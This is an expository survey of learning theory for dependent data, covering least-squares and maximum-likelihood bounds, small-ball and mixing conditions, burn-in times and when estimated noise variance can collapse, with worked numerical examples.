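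Their data come from one run of a dynamical system in which each state is an unknown function of the previous state plus noise, so every input depends on all the earlier noise. Ziemann and Tu point out that the chained bound on the offset complexity is still the same, up to constants, as for independent inputs, and does not depend on how strong the dependence is.

*Physics-informed learning under mixing* (2025) proves a high-probability version by splitting the chain into three parts and bounding each. *Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory* (Wang and Tyagi, 2026) studies a system that switches at random between several modes, each with its own function. ERM can learn a mode only from the steps on which it occurs, so the bound depends on the number of steps in the run multiplied by the mode's probability. For example, a mode that occurs 10% of the time in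 a run of 10,000 steps has about 1,000 useful observations.

### Discarding poor hypotheses

ERM keeps one hypothesis, whereas *regressor elimination*, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced, keeps every reward model (or "regressor") whose total squared error is close to the smallest so far. It then chooses actions to explore where the remaining models disagree. The algorithm needs a cutoff that never discards the true model but eventually discards every other one.

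With probability at least $1-\delta$, the inequality $\tfrac12D(f)\le Z(f)+5.75\ln(N/\delta)$ holds for all hypotheses and all times, and it provides such a cutoff. Since $D(f)$ cannot be negative, $Z(f)\ge-5.75\ln(N/\delta)$ for every $f$. The total squared error of $f^*$ therefore never exceeds the smallest total by more than $5.75\ln(N/\delta)$, so a cutoff at that distance always keeps $f^*$. Because $f^*$ remains a candidate, every surviving hypothesis has $Z(f)\le5.75\ln(N/\delta)$. Substituting this into the inequality gives $D(f)\le23\ln(N/\delta)$.

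With 1,000 regressors and $\delta=0.01$, the cutoff is 66. After 10,000 rounds, every surviving regressor has a mean squared distance of at most 0.026, twice the bound for ERM. A regressor whose expected squared distance is 0.05 in every round must be eliminated by about round 5,300. A cutoff from Azuma–Hoeffding would have to be 480 at 10,000 rounds and would keep growing like the square root of the number of rounds.

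Agarwal and colleagues use a square-root form of Freedman's inequality. Their cutoff is $18\ln(1/\delta_t)$ and their bound for survivors is $100\ln(1/\delta_t)$, where $\delta_t$ is a failure probability that shrinks with $t$. They assume the increments are at most 1. The excess loss is at most 1, but its difference from its mean can be nearly 2, for example when a regressor predicts 1, the true mean is close to 0 and the outcome is 1. Correcting this changes the constants to 20 and 107. For ERM in the running example, the corrected argument bounds the mean by 0.10, which is worse than the Azuma–Hoeffding bound. At 100,000 observations it gives 0.010, which is better than Azuma–Hoeffding.

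They also show how much the loss can depend on the choice of regressors. For any set of decision rules that contains the best one, they construct regressors that lead to the same decisions. The best rule's regressor is exactly right, and all the others are off by at least 1/20 in squared distance on every action. The algorithm then discards the wrong regressors after a number of rounds proportional to $\ln(N/\delta)$ and loses nothing afterwards. For some other sets of regressors, no algorithm can avoid a loss of order $\sqrt T$, up to factors that depend on the number of actions and regressors.

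*Active Learning with Neural Networks* also proves the reverse bound, that $Z(f)$ is at most $\tfrac32D(f)$ plus a logarithmic term. This lets a learner keep a close approximation of the truth even when the truth is not a candidate. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* applies the same tool to a finite class, simultaneously for every block of consecutive rounds, with a logarithmic term of $8\ln(NT^2/\delta)$.

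### The Bernstein condition

Only one property of squared error mattered in the first proof: the variance of the excess loss was at most a multiple of its mean. The *Bernstein condition* states a more general version. For some constants $B>0$ and $0\le\beta\le1$, and for every hypothesis and every step,

$$\mathbb E[z_t(f)^2\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}]\le B\,\big(\mathbb E[z_t(f)\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}]\big)^\beta .$$

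Realisable squared error satisfies it with $B=4$ and $\beta=1$. In general, if the average excess risk is $r$, Freedman's inequality limits the fluctuation of the average excess loss to about $\sqrt{Br^\beta\ln(N/\delta)/n}$. ERM can be misled only if $r$ is no larger than this, which gives

$$r\lesssim\Big(\frac{B\ln(N/\delta)}n\Big)^{1/(2-\beta)} .$$

The rate is $1/n$ for $\beta=1$, $n^{-2/3}$ for $\beta=1/2$, and $1/\sqrt n$ for $\beta=0$. When $\beta=0$, the condition requires only that the excess loss have a bounded second moment.

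For classification with 0–1 loss, whether the condition holds depends on the label noise. Suppose each label agrees with the best classifier with probability 0.8, given the past and the input. Where another classifier disagrees with the best one, its excess loss is 1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. The mean is 0.6 and the mean square is 1, so $\beta=1$ and $B=1/0.6$. If the best classifier is in the class, the excess risk of ERM in the running example is at most 0.0055. If the labels agree with the best classifier with probability only 0.53, $B$ is about 17 and the bound is 0.055, which is no better than the one from Azuma–Hoeffding.

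For squared error, the term $g_t^2$ in the excess loss comes from the curvature of the loss. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, 2022) uses curvature without assuming realisability or anything else about how the outcomes arise. With $K$ experts and squared error on $[-1,1]$, the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most $32\ln K$ minus half the total squared distance between the learner's predictions and the best expert's. However, this learner predicts with a weighted average of the experts, which ERM cannot do because it has to choose one.

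### Log loss and Hellinger distance

Maximum likelihood is ERM with *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis assigned to the observed outcome. The excess log loss has no upper limit, because a hypothesis may assign a probability close to zero to an outcome that then occurs. So Freedman's inequality does not apply directly, but taking a square root serves the same purpose.

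Let $p_t$ be the probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to the possible outcomes at step $t$, given the past and the input, and let $p_t^*$ be the true ones. Their squared *Hellinger distance* is

$$H_t^2=\tfrac12\sum_y\big(\sqrt{p_t(y)}-\sqrt{p_t^*(y)}\big)^2=1-\sum_y\sqrt{p_t(y)\,p_t^*(y)} .$$

When outcomes follow $p_t^*$, the expected value of $\sqrt{p_t(y_t)/p_t^*(y_t)}$ is at most the sum on the right, which is $1-H_t^2\le e^{-H_t^2}$. Multiplying these factors together shows that

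$$\exp\Big(\sum_{s\le t}H_s^2-\tfrac12\sum_{s\le t}\ln\frac{p_s^*(y_s)}{p_s(y_s)}\Big)$$

is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality and a union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every hypothesis in the class satisfies

$$\sum_tH_t^2\le\tfrac12\sum_t\ln\frac{p_t^*(y_t)}{p_t(y_t)}+\ln(N/\delta).$$

The sum of logarithms is the total excess log loss. If the class contains the true probabilities, this sum is at most zero for the maximum-likelihood hypothesis, so that hypothesis's total squared Hellinger distance from the true probabilities is at most $\ln(N/\delta)$. In the running example this bound is 11.5, or 0.0012 per observation. Realisability is a stronger assumption here than for squared error, because the class must contain the whole conditional distribution of the outcome, not only its mean.

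For outcomes that are 0 or 1, the two assumptions coincide. The squared difference between two probabilities is then at most $2H_t^2$, so maximum likelihood has a total squared distance of at most $2\ln(N/\delta)$, the same bound as for least squares with $\sigma=1/2$. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, similarly note that in online prediction under realisability, an algorithm whose total log loss is close to that of the best hypothesis also has a small total squared distance from the true mean, even when its inputs depend on its earlier predictions.

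## What if the data hardly show the difference between two functions?

In the running example of 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 observations, the basic inequality of least squares implies that the total squared distance between ERM's choice and the true function is at most 23 on the observed inputs. The two functions may differ much more on fresh inputs.

Write $g=f-f^*$ for the difference between a hypothesis and the truth. *Lower isometry* is the property that the average square of $g$ on the data is at least a fixed fraction $\theta$ of its expected average square:

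$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n g(x_t)^2\;\ge\;\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n g(x_t)^2\Big].$$

If this inequality holds with $\theta=1/2$ for every function in the class, we can double a bound on the measured distance to get a bound on the expected distance. The bad event is that the measured distance is close to zero for some function far from the truth.

*Learning without Concentration* (Mendelson, 2014) gives the modern treatment of this event for least squares over a convex class with independent data. Mendelson starts from the *version space*, the set of functions that agree with $f^*$ on every observed input. Without noise, ERM makes a large error only if the version space contains a function far from $f^*$. When there is noise, ERM can also choose a distant function because it correlates with the noise. Mendelson's bound on ERM's distance from $f^*$ is the larger of two radii, one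 for each kind of failure. The noise radius can become very small as the noise disappears, whereas older bounds for bounded functions do not depend on the noise level.

### Why only the lower tail matters

If a function's average square on the data exceeds its expected value, the function looks farther from the truth than it is. That makes ERM less likely to choose it, so we only need to rule out averages that are too low. Mendelson points out that a two-sided bound requires much more structure in the class, while the lower bound holds almost without assumptions.

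The terms $g(x_t)^2$ cannot be negative. One huge term can push their sum far above its mean, but no single term can pull the sum far below it unless rare large terms make up most of the mean. In the exponential-moment proof, this difference appears as the inequality

$$e^{-x}\le 1-x+\tfrac12x^2\qquad\text{for all }x\ge0 .$$

No such inequality holds for $e^{x}$, which eventually outgrows every quadratic, so Freedman's inequality needs a bound $R$ on the size of the increments.

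Let $X_1,X_2,\dots$ be non-negative, and let $m_t$ and $s_t$ be the expected values of $X_t$ and $X_t^2$ given the past. For a fixed $\lambda>0$, taking conditional expectations gives

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{-\lambda X_t}\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}\big]\le1-\lambda m_t+\tfrac12\lambda^2s_t\le e^{-\lambda m_t+\lambda^2s_t/2}.$$

So $\exp\big(\sum_{i\le t}(\lambda m_i-\lambda X_i-\tfrac12\lambda^2s_i)\big)$ is a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

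$$\sum_{t=1}^nX_t\ge\sum_{t=1}^nm_t-\frac\lambda2\sum_{t=1}^ns_t-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}\lambda .$$

The terms need finite second moments but need not be bounded above. Lugosi and Neu (2023), in *Online-to-PAC Conversions*, use a one-sided bound of this kind for non-negative losses whose second moment is at most $\sigma^2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average of the relevant losses falls below its conditional mean by at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, even if the losses are heavy-tailed.

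Now let $X_t=g(x_t)^2$, with predictions between 0 and 1. Then $X_t^2\le X_t$, so $s_t\le m_t$. With $\lambda=1$ and a union bound over $N$ hypotheses, the total squared distance given the past, $D(f)$, satisfies

$$D(f)\le2\sum_{t=1}^ng(x_t)^2+2\ln(N/\delta)$$

for every hypothesis at once. In the running example, we can split $\delta$ equally between this event and the noise event. The total $D(\hat f)$ is then at most 73, or 0.0073 per observation. Freedman's inequality gave 0.0066 directly, so measuring the distance on the data first costs little here.

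### A rare event

Suppose that $f$ and $f^*$ differ by 1 on an event of probability $p=0.01$ and agree everywhere else. The expected value of their average squared difference over the sample is then 0.01. In 100 independent observations, the event never occurs with probability $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$, and the measured difference is then zero. The one-sided inequality bounds this probability by $e^{-np/2}\approx0.61$, which is valid but loose. To reduce the probability of missing the event to 1%, we need 459 observations, but the inequality guarantees this only with 922 or more.

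When predictions are bounded, this collapse does limited harm. A function that differs from the truth only where no data fell can't be far from it on average, and the term $2\ln(N/\delta)$ covers the loss, which shrinks like $1/n$ per observation. But if the two functions differ by 10 on the same event, their expected average squared difference is 1, and the data still show no difference 37% of the time.

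To see which differences are easy to detect, suppose that $m_t=m$ and $s_t\le Cm^2$ at every step. Choosing $\lambda=1/(2Cm)$ gives

$$\mathbb P\Big(\sum_{t=1}^nX_t\le\tfrac12nm\Big)\le e^{-n/(8C)} .$$

The constant $C$ compares the fourth moment of $g$ with the square of its second moment. It does not change if we multiply $g$ by a constant.

| Difference between the two functions | $C$ | Observations for lower isometry with $\theta=1/2$ and 99% probability |
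|---|---|---|
| Constant size on half of all inputs, zero elsewhere | 2 | 74 |
| Normally distributed with mean zero | 3 | 111 |
| Constant size on 1% of inputs, zero elsewhere | 100 | 3,685 |
| Constant size on 0.01% of inputs, zero elsewhere | 10,000 | 368,414 |

Mendelson's *small-ball condition* excludes the last kind of difference without using fourth moments. It requires constants $u>0$ and $q>0$ such that, for any two functions in the class, the absolute value of their difference is at least $u$ times its root mean square with probability at least $q$. A normally distributed difference with mean zero satisfies this with $u=1$ and $q\approx0.32$, however small its variance. If a difference is nonzero only on an event of probability $p$, then $q$ can be at most $p$.

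### When the process gets stuck

For dependent data, the martingale inequality compares the measured squares with $D(f)$, whose terms are expected squares *given the past* and can also be very small.

Suppose a machine starts in mode A or mode B with equal probability and switches modes with probability 1/10,000 at each step, and that $f$ and $f^*$ agree in mode A and differ by 1 in mode B. Over 10,000 steps, the expected total squared difference is 5,000. But with probability 0.18 the machine starts in mode A and stays there, so the measured total is zero. On that path, $D(f)$ is only about 1.5, because at each step after the first, the conditional probability of being in mode B is 1/10,000. The martingale inequality easily holds, but on a new run $f$ will differ from $f^*$ at half the steps on average.

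Ziemann and Tu measure error on a fresh, independent run with the same distribution. To bound this error in terms of $D(f)$, we must assume that the process doesn't get stuck for too long.

### Small balls in blocks

Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, make the small-ball condition hold after every possible past. A real-valued process $Z_t$ satisfies their *block martingale small-ball condition* with parameters $(k,\nu,p)$ if, for every $j\ge0$,

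$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\mathbb P\big(|Z_{j+i}|\ge\nu\mid\mathcal G_j\big)\ge p .$$

We should therefore expect the process to be at least $\nu$ in size on a fraction $p$ of the next $k$ steps, whatever has happened so far. It may be small for a while, as long as it probably recovers within $k$ steps.

The one-sided inequality turns this into a lower bound on the sum of squares. Cut the data into $M=\lfloor n/k\rfloor$ blocks, and let $B_\ell$ be the fraction of steps in block $\ell$ on which $|Z_t|\ge\nu$. Given everything before the block, $B_\ell$ has a mean of at least $p$, and it lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=1/2$, the supermartingale argument gives $\sum_\ell B_\ell>Mp/2$, except with probability at most $e^{-Mp/8}$. Hence

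$$\mathbb P\Big(\sum_{t=1}^nZ_t^2\le\tfrac12\nu^2p\,kM\Big)\le e^{-Mp/8}.$$

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker version, with $p^2/8$ in place of both $p/2$ and $p/8$. For $p=3/20$, the value they use for linear systems, 99% confidence takes 1,638 blocks with $p^2/8$ in the exponent and 246 with $p/8$. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear System Identification from a Finite Set* (2024) applies the condition to $N$ candidate systems, with exponent $3M/320 = Mp/16$. For a one-dimensional system with 1,000 candidates and $\delta=0.01$, it requires 1,302 blocks.

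For the machine with two modes, let $Z_t$ be the difference $g(x_t)$. Starting from mode A, the chance of being in mode B averages 0.28 over the next 10,000 steps, so the condition holds with $k=10{,}000$, $\nu=1$ and $p=0.28$. With this $k$, a run of 10,000 steps is a single block, and we would need about 130 blocks, or 1.3 million steps, for 99% confidence.

### Why slow mixing can make estimation easier

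Simchowitz and colleagues developed the condition for linear systems $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+\eta_t$, where $x_t$ is a vector, $A$ is an unknown matrix and $\eta_t$ is fresh normal noise. ERM estimates $A$ by regressing each state on the one before it. A wrong matrix goes undetected if the states hardly vary in the direction where it differs from $A$.

The noise added at each step prevents this. Given the state at time $j$, the component of $x_{j+i}$ in any direction is normally distributed, with variance that grows with $i as noise accumulates. A normal variable is at least one standard deviation from zero with probability at least 0.3, whatever its mean. Let $\nu$ be the standard deviation after half a block. At every step in the second half of the block, the component then exceeds $\nu$ in size with probability at least 0.3, so the average probability over the whole block is at least $p=3/20$.

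A longer block gives the noise more time to accumulate, which increases $\nu$, but it leaves fewer blocks and so weakens the probability bound. Simchowitz and colleagues choose the longest block that their sample-size condition allows.

Linear systems are easier to estimate when the influence of past states fades slowly, even though the usual analyses of dependent data give worse bounds for such processes. In one dimension, with $x_{t+1}=ax_t+\eta_t$ and noise of variance 1, the long-run variance of the states is $1/(1-a^2)$. The states are therefore larger when $a$ is close to 1, which makes $a$ easier to estimate. After 10,000 steps, the standard error is about 0.0044 for $a=0.9$ and 0.0014 for $a=0.99$. At $a=1$ the states have no stationary distribution, but the error after $n$ steps falls like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

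The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues considers three bad events: the noise correlates too strongly with the states, the sum of squared states is too small in some direction, or that sum is far too large. The last event matters only because the proof covers the set of directions with a finite net, and the bound depends only logarithmically on the sum's size. To control the noise, they divide its correlation with the states by the square root of the states' random sum of squares and bound this ratio directly, because bounding the numerator and denominator separately would give a weaker result for slowly mixing systems.

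Their general theorem has very loose constants. For $a=0.9$, $\delta=0.01$ and the shortest usable block, it applies only from about 17,000 observations. Even with the best block length, its error bound reaches 0.1 only at about 100 million observations. Their separate analysis of the one-dimensional case has sharper constants.

### Hypercontractivity and the dependency matrix

The block condition requires checking what happens after every possible past, which is hard for nonlinear functions. Ziemann and Tu assume instead that the fourth and second moments of each difference, averaged over the whole run, satisfy

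$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^ng(x_t)^4\Big]\le C\,\Big(\mathbb E\Big[\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^ng(x_t)^2\Big]\Big)^\alpha$$

for some $C>0$ and $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. They call this *trajectory hypercontractivity*. Any function of size at most $B$ satisfies it with $\alpha=1$ and $C=B^2$. The case $\alpha=2$ is the scale-free condition from the table, and it implies a small-ball condition. A finite class always satisfies it with $\alpha=2$ for some $C$. So does any class on a finite set of inputs, with $C=1/\mu$ if every input has probability at least $\mu$ at every step.

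Since these moments ignore the order of the data, we need a separate measure of dependence. Ziemann and Tu use the *dependency matrix* $\Gamma$ of Paul-Marie Samson. It has ones on the diagonal and zeros below. For $i<j$, the entry is

$$\Gamma_{ij}=\sqrt{2\sup_A\big\|\mathbb P(x_j,x_{j+1},\dots\mid A)-\mathbb P(x_j,x_{j+1},\dots)\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}}},$$

where $A$ ranges over events that depend on the observations up to time $i$, and the total-variation norm is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The entry shows how much information from time $i$ could change the forecast for time $j$ onwards. The operator norm $\|\Gamma\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It equals 1 for independent data and is of order $n$ when every observation is a copy of the first.

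Samson's inequality has the same form as the one-sided martingale bound, but with ordinary expectations. For non-negative $X_t=h(x_t)$,

$$\mathbb E\,e^{-\lambda\sum_tX_t}\le\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_t\mathbb E[X_t]+\tfrac12\lambda^2\|\Gamma\|^2\sum_t\mathbb E[X_t^2]\Big).$$

The factor $\|\Gamma\|^2$ is the price for no longer conditioning on the past. If $m$ is the expected average of $X_t=g(x_t)^2$, hypercontractivity and the best choice of $\lambda$ give

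$$\mathbb P\Big(\sum_tX_t\le\tfrac12nm\Big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{n\,m^{2-\alpha}}{8C\|\Gamma\|^2}\Big).$$

For the machine with two modes, $C=2$ and $\|\Gamma\|^2$ approaches $10^8$ in long runs, so 99% confidence would take more than seven billion steps, compared with 1.3 million for the block argument. This bound is so much larger because it grows with the square of the time the machine's mode takes to become nearly independent of its earlier mode, while the block bound grows only linearly with that time.

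### Learning with little mixing

The main theorem of Ziemann and Tu bounds the error of least squares on a fresh run. It assumes that the class contains the true function and that all differences $f-f^*$ have size at most $B$. It also assumes that the set of differences is *star-shaped*, which means that shrinking a difference towards zero never leaves the set. For any radius $r$ between 0 and $B$,

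$$\mathbb E\|\hat f-f^*\|^2\le 8\,\mathbb E[\mathsf M_n]+r^2+B^2\,|\mathcal F_r|\exp\Big(-\frac{n\,r^{4-2\alpha}}{8C\|\Gamma\|^2}\Big).$$

Here $\|f-f^*\|^2$ is the expected average squared distance on a fresh run, the martingale offset complexity $\mathsf M_n$ bounds the squared distance on the observed inputs, and $\mathcal F_r$ is a finite net of differences.

The term $8\,\mathbb E[\mathsf M_n]$ covers the case in which lower isometry holds. The factor 8 comes from extending the bound from the net to the whole class. For functions at distance exactly $r$ from the truth, the one-sided inequality shows that each member of the net has a root mean square difference from the truth of at least $r/\sqrt2$ on the data. Every other function at that distance is within $r/\sqrt8$ of a member, so its root mean square difference on the data is at least $r/\sqrt2-r/\sqrt8=r/\sqrt8$. For a function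 farther away, we can shrink its difference from the truth until the distance is $r$. This scales the measured and expected squares equally, so the inequality also holds for the original function.

The term $r^2$ accounts for functions very close to the truth. Choosing one of them adds little error, so we do not need to use the data to tell them apart. The radius $r$ appears only in the proof, not in ERM itself.

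The last term accounts for the possibility that lower isometry fails. The probability of this is at most the exponential times the number of functions in the net, and even then the squared distance is at most $B^2$.

With $\alpha=2$, the exponent does not contain $r$. We can then choose $r^2$ below the offset complexity, and the exponential term becomes negligible once $n$ is large enough. The sample size at which this happens is called the *burn-in time*. Dependence increases the burn-in time but does not affect the main term after it. Ziemann and Tu call this "learning with little mixing".

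For example, suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, with $B=1$ and $C=10$, so the net needs at most one function per hypothesis. The last term falls below 0.0001 after about 1,300 observations if they are independent, and after about 129,000 if $\|\Gamma\|^2=100$. With 129,000 observations and noise scale $\sigma=1/2$, the term $8\,\mathbb E[\mathsf M_n]$ is at most about 0.001, however dependent the observations are.

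If we know only that the functions are bounded, then $\alpha=1$ and the exponent contains $r^2$. To keep the last term below 0.0001 with 129,000 observations, $r^2$ would have to be 0.1, which is a hundred times the main term. Dependence then multiplies the error, rather than only increasing the number of observations needed before the good rate holds.

The dependence may fade quite slowly. For classes with a fixed number of parameters and $\alpha=2$, it is enough that $\|\Gamma\|^2$ grows no faster than $n^{1-\epsilon}$ for some $\epsilon>0$. The requirement is stricter for larger classes. For example, if the logarithm of the covering number at scale $s$ grows like $1/s$, then $\|\Gamma\|^2$ must grow more slowly than $n^{2/3}$.

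Realisability matters here too, because without it slow mixing can reduce the effective sample size however much data is collected. Ziemann and Tu cite a lower bound by Dheeraj Nagaraj and colleagues that shows this for linear regression in the worst case.

### A simulation of the burn-in time

Ziemann and Tu tested the prediction on a nonlinear system with 25 dimensions. To get each new state, they multiplied the old state by a matrix, halved the negative entries of the result, and added normal noise of variance 0.01. The matrix had a random orientation, with twelve eigenvalues equal to $\rho$ and thirteen equal to $\rho/3$, where $\rho$ was 0.9 or 0.99. With the larger $\rho$, past states influence the system for longer.

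They fitted the matrix by least squares to one run of the system and, for comparison, to independent observations, taking the state at each time $t$ from a separate run. At each time, the state had the same distribution in both data sets, so only the dependence between states differed. They repeated this with 20 training sets and estimated each fitted matrix's excess risk by averaging over 1,000 new runs.

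As the data sets grew, the risk from the single run approached the risk from independent data. This required more data with $\rho=0.99$ than with $\rho=0.9$, as the theory predicts.

The theory greatly overstates the burn-in time needed. Ziemann and Tu's formula for a sufficient burn-in time in this system gives about $10^{11}$ steps for $\rho=0.9$ and $10^{17}$ for $\rho=0.99$, ignoring a constant and logarithmic factors. A run of $10^{11}$ steps would take up 20 terabytes at the simulation's numerical precision, but they ran everything on a single machine. They note that the formula's dependence on the dimension is far from the best possible.

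### Later work

*Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (2024) improves the main term. For a class with $d$ parameters, it proves a high-probability bound proportional to $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/n$ times the appropriate noise level, after a burn-in time polynomial in the problem's parameters. In realisable bounded linear regression, the burn-in lasts roughly until the inputs have varied in every direction, which makes the regression solution unique.

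Without these tools, *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) recovers the classical ERM rate $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, but $n$ is an effective sample size smaller than the number of observations. The two numbers are closer when the dependence fades faster.

Two other papers from 2025 apply one-sided bounds to learning with physical knowledge, such as a differential equation that the true function nearly satisfies. *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method* assumes a small-ball condition on the closed convex hull of the class, although its proof needs the condition only for differences from the target. *Physics-informed learning under mixing* handles dependent data by assuming Samson's inequality directly, with a constant $S$ in place of $\|\Gamma\|^2$. It verifies hypercontractivity with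 $\alpha=2$ for smooth functions when the density of the inputs is bounded above and below by positive constants at every step. After the burn-in time, its bound is a slow term multiplied by a power of the true function's deviation from the equation, plus a fast term of order $1/n$. If the true function satisfies the equation exactly, only the fast term remains.

Tirukkonda and Dasarathy (July 2026), in *Mixing-Free and Signal-Optimal Learning of Gaussian Graphical Models from Glauber Dynamics*, used fresh noise to find which nodes of a network are neighbours from a single run. At each step, one randomly chosen node takes a new value, equal to a weighted sum of its neighbours' values plus normal noise, while the others keep theirs. One of their two algorithms regresses each node's new values on the current values of other nodes. Most rows of that regression repeat old values, but a row that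 follows an update of one of the other nodes contains new noise, which keeps the sum of squares from becoming too small.

With $v$ nodes, at most $d$ neighbours per node and a weakest link of normalised strength $\kappa$, this algorithm needs about $vd^2/\kappa^2$ updates, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier methods that did not require the process to mix scaled like $\kappa^{-5}$. For $\kappa=0.1$, $\kappa^{-5}$ is 100,000, while $\kappa^{-2}$ is 100. The logarithmic factors depend on the network and the starting values, but the number of updates can stay polynomial in $v$ even when mixing takes exponentially long.

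In *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object that trajectory hypercontractivity is hard to verify. The 2024 result replaces it with a condition that holds for many smooth, bounded functions, but the known constants can make the burn-in time exponential in the dimension. Both results also rely on special properties of squared error. Some processes, such as human dialogue, are interesting because they do not mix.

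Shekhtman and colleagues therefore study many independent runs of the same process, which would solve the problem of the machine with two modes. A hundred runs of 100 steps contain as many observations as one run of 10,000, but the chance that they all start in mode A is $2^{-100}$. Treating each run as a single observation would give an error of order $1/m$ for $m$ runs, however long the runs are. For maximum likelihood in a realisable model, Shekhtman and colleagues reduce the squared error in the parameters to order $1/(mn)$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the length of each run.

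They first show that the squared Hellinger distance between the estimated and true distributions of a whole run is at most of order $1/m$. When the estimated parameters are close to the true ones, this distance is approximately quadratic in the parameter error, with weights given by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a run's probability responds to the parameters. If every direction in parameter space keeps affecting the data, the Fisher information grows in proportion to $n$, which supplies the missing factor of $n$. If some direction hardly affects the data, its Fisher information stays small, and the bound on the error in that direction remains large.

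## When can an estimated variance collapse, and what prevents it?

Lower isometry concerns the average squared distance between two functions, measured on the data. Proofs and algorithms often also use the data to estimate the noise variance. The usual estimate is the average squared *residual*, where a residual is an outcome minus the fitted prediction. Residuals tend to be smaller than the noise because ERM fits the function to make them small.

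A variance estimate near zero shrinks the error bar in a confidence bound to almost nothing, and in a penalty on unreliable hypotheses it makes an unreliable hypothesis look safe. A Gaussian likelihood can grow without limit as the estimated variance and the residuals both approach zero. In weighted regression, where each observation is weighted by one over its estimated variance, a single observation can dominate the fit. Suppose we average 100 measurements that each have a true variance of 1, and the variance estimates are all correct except one, which is 0.0001. That measurement gets 99% of the weight. The weighted average then has a standard deviation of 0.99 instead of the 0.1 that equal weights would give, while the usual formula reports a standard error of 0.01.

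### The residual identity

Let $f^*$ be the true conditional mean, $w_t$ the noise and $g_t=f(x_t)-f^*(x_t)$ the error of a hypothesis $f$, as before. The residual of $f$ at step $t$ is $w_t-g_t$. Squaring and adding gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^n\big(y_t-f(x_t)\big)^2=\sum_{t=1}^nw_t^2-\Big(2\sum_{t=1}^nw_tg_t-\sum_{t=1}^ng_t^2\Big).$$

The residual sum of squares equals the noise's sum of squares minus a correction term. This term is twice the correlation between the noise and the estimation error, minus the squared distance between the fitted and true functions. The basic inequality of least squares shows that the term cannot be negative for ERM in a realisable class, so the residuals understate the noise by this amount.

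The supermartingale that bounded the martingale offset complexity also bounds this bracket. For $\sigma^2$-sub-Gaussian noise and a class of $N$ hypotheses, setting $\lambda=1/\sigma^2$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis satisfies

$$2\sum_tw_tg_t-\sum_tg_t^2\le2\sigma^2\ln(N/\delta).$$

In the running example of 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 observations and $\delta=0.01$, the right side is $23\sigma^2$, or $0.0023\sigma^2$ per observation. Overfitting therefore lowers the variance estimate by less than 0.25%.

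This result does not need lower isometry, because the residuals on the observed inputs give a good variance estimate even if the empirical risk minimiser is far from $f^*$ on inputs that never occurred. The upper bound on the bracket doesn't need realisability either, provided $f^*(x_t)$ is still the conditional mean. If the class omits $f^*$, the bracket can become negative, and the variance estimate is then too large, which is usually the safer error.

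### What the noise has to supply

The identity shows only that the residuals are nearly as large as the noise in the sample. That noise may itself be unusually small. To rule this out, suppose that at every step, given the past and the current input, the noise has variance at least $v$ and fourth moment at most $K$. The one-sided inequality for non-negative terms, applied to $w_t^2$, gives with probability at least $1-\delta$

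$$\sum_{t=1}^nw_t^2\ge nv-\sqrt{2nK\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

For normal noise, $v=\sigma^2$ and $K=3\sigma^4$, so with 10,000 observations the average squared noise is at least $0.947\sigma^2$ with 99% probability. Fluctuation in the noise can therefore lower the variance estimate about twenty times as much as overfitting can. If we split $\delta$ equally between the two events, the estimate is at least 94% of the true variance.

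Both conditions on the noise matter. Suppose each reading from an instrument independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being off by 100 in a random direction, and is otherwise exact. The noise variance is 1, but there is a 37% chance that 10,000 readings contain no error, in which case a perfect fit has zero residuals. The fourth moment is 10,000, which makes the bound above negative. The lower limit on the conditional variance fails if the earlier machine with two modes is noisy in only one of them. A run spent in the quiet mode then gives a small estimate that may be wrong for the next run.

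When no lower limit $v$ is available but the noise is at most $b$ in size, we can compare the residuals with the total conditional variance $\sum_tv_t$ directly. Since $w_t^4\le b^2w_t^2$, choosing $\lambda=1/b^2$ in the one-sided inequality and adding the bound on the bracket gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sum_tv_t\le2\sum_t\big(y_t-\hat f(x_t)\big)^2+4\sigma^2\ln\frac{2N}\delta+2b^2\ln\frac2\delta .$$

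*Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation* (Pacchiano, 2025) proves a bound of the same form for data that a bandit algorithm collects, and a matching bound in the other direction. If outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, the last two terms above add up to 23 in the running example, whereas the corresponding term in Pacchiano's bound is 619. The algorithm adds a margin of this kind to its estimate so that, with high probability, it never uses a variance below the true one. Noise between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, or 2,500 in total, so adding a margin of 619 loses much of the information the data could give about small variances.

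### Ninety features and a hundred points

Collapse occurs when the class is large relative to the data. The bound on the bracket, $2\sigma^2\ln(N/\delta)$, reaches $n\sigma^2$ when $\ln(N/\delta)=n/2$, and beyond that it no longer rules out residuals of zero.

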